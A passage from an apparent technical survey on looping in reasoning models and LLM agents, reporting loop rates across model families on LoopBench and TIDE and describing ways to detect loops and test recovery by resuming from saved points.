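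Duan, Pang and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that were chosen to provoke loops and include logical paradoxes and long division to many decimal places. They report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with the AIME results. Separating loops of repeated digits from loops of repeated statements resolves much of the conflict.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
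|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both Qwen families, but digit loops become more common in Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 didn't loop at all on the AIME 2025 problems or on a set of graduate-level questions, so their rates on LoopBench don't represent ordinary use.

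For agents, *TIDE* measures the share of actions spent repeating a cycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in five text-based environments, while Mistral-7B reached 63.3% in FrozenLake, a small grid game. Larger models usually looped less, but not always. From the 4-billion- to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share fell from 36.7% to 5.7% in a shopping task but rose from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake. A model's result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 1.4% in one test of computer use and 21.6% in another.

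Nobody appears to have published comparable loop rates for the strongest models of late 2026. Low rates in the best models of 2025 suggest that simple loops may be rare in these newer models, but longer tasks give an agent more chances to enter one.

### Which tests carry over from small agents

Analysts can still check for repeated states by looking at the environment instead of the context. If a coding agent runs the same command on the same files and gets the same error, the environment hasn't changed, even though the conversation has grown. Such a repeat is good evidence of a loop but no longer proof.

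*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses a simple version of this check, which flags an agent that makes the same tool call with identical arguments on at least three consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4% of runs for one model and 28.9% for another. Like the stuck rule in Overcooked, the check can miss an agent that alternates between two actions and wrongly flag one that is waiting.

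Simple warnings can come early enough to be useful. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), failed runs that triggered a warning for looping or another problem used 47% to 64% of their tokens after the first warning, depending on task difficulty.

Uniformly random actions don't suit language-model agents, since nearly all tokens are wrong at any given step and a random terminal command could delete files. Raising the temperature is less disruptive, but it may only change the wording of a plan that the agent keeps repeating. Random changes to the agent's observations might also help. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), moderate observation noise was correlated with fewer loops and more successes, but it wasn't shown to cause them.

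The most direct test for small agents is to save the game at the start of a loop and continue from there in different ways. The same test works for language models. Pipis and colleagues cut off a response by the smallest OpenThinker3 model just before its final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's 50 continuations contained a key insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. The text before the cut still allowed progress, but the student gave the useful next steps too little probability.

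A second response gave a different result. The teacher corrected the mistake and solved the problem every time it took over at the student's first contradiction, but all five of its greedy continuations got stuck too when it took over much later, after the student had gone round in circles several times. Continuing from several earlier points can therefore show when the context began contributing to the failure and how much of it to remove before the agent tries again.
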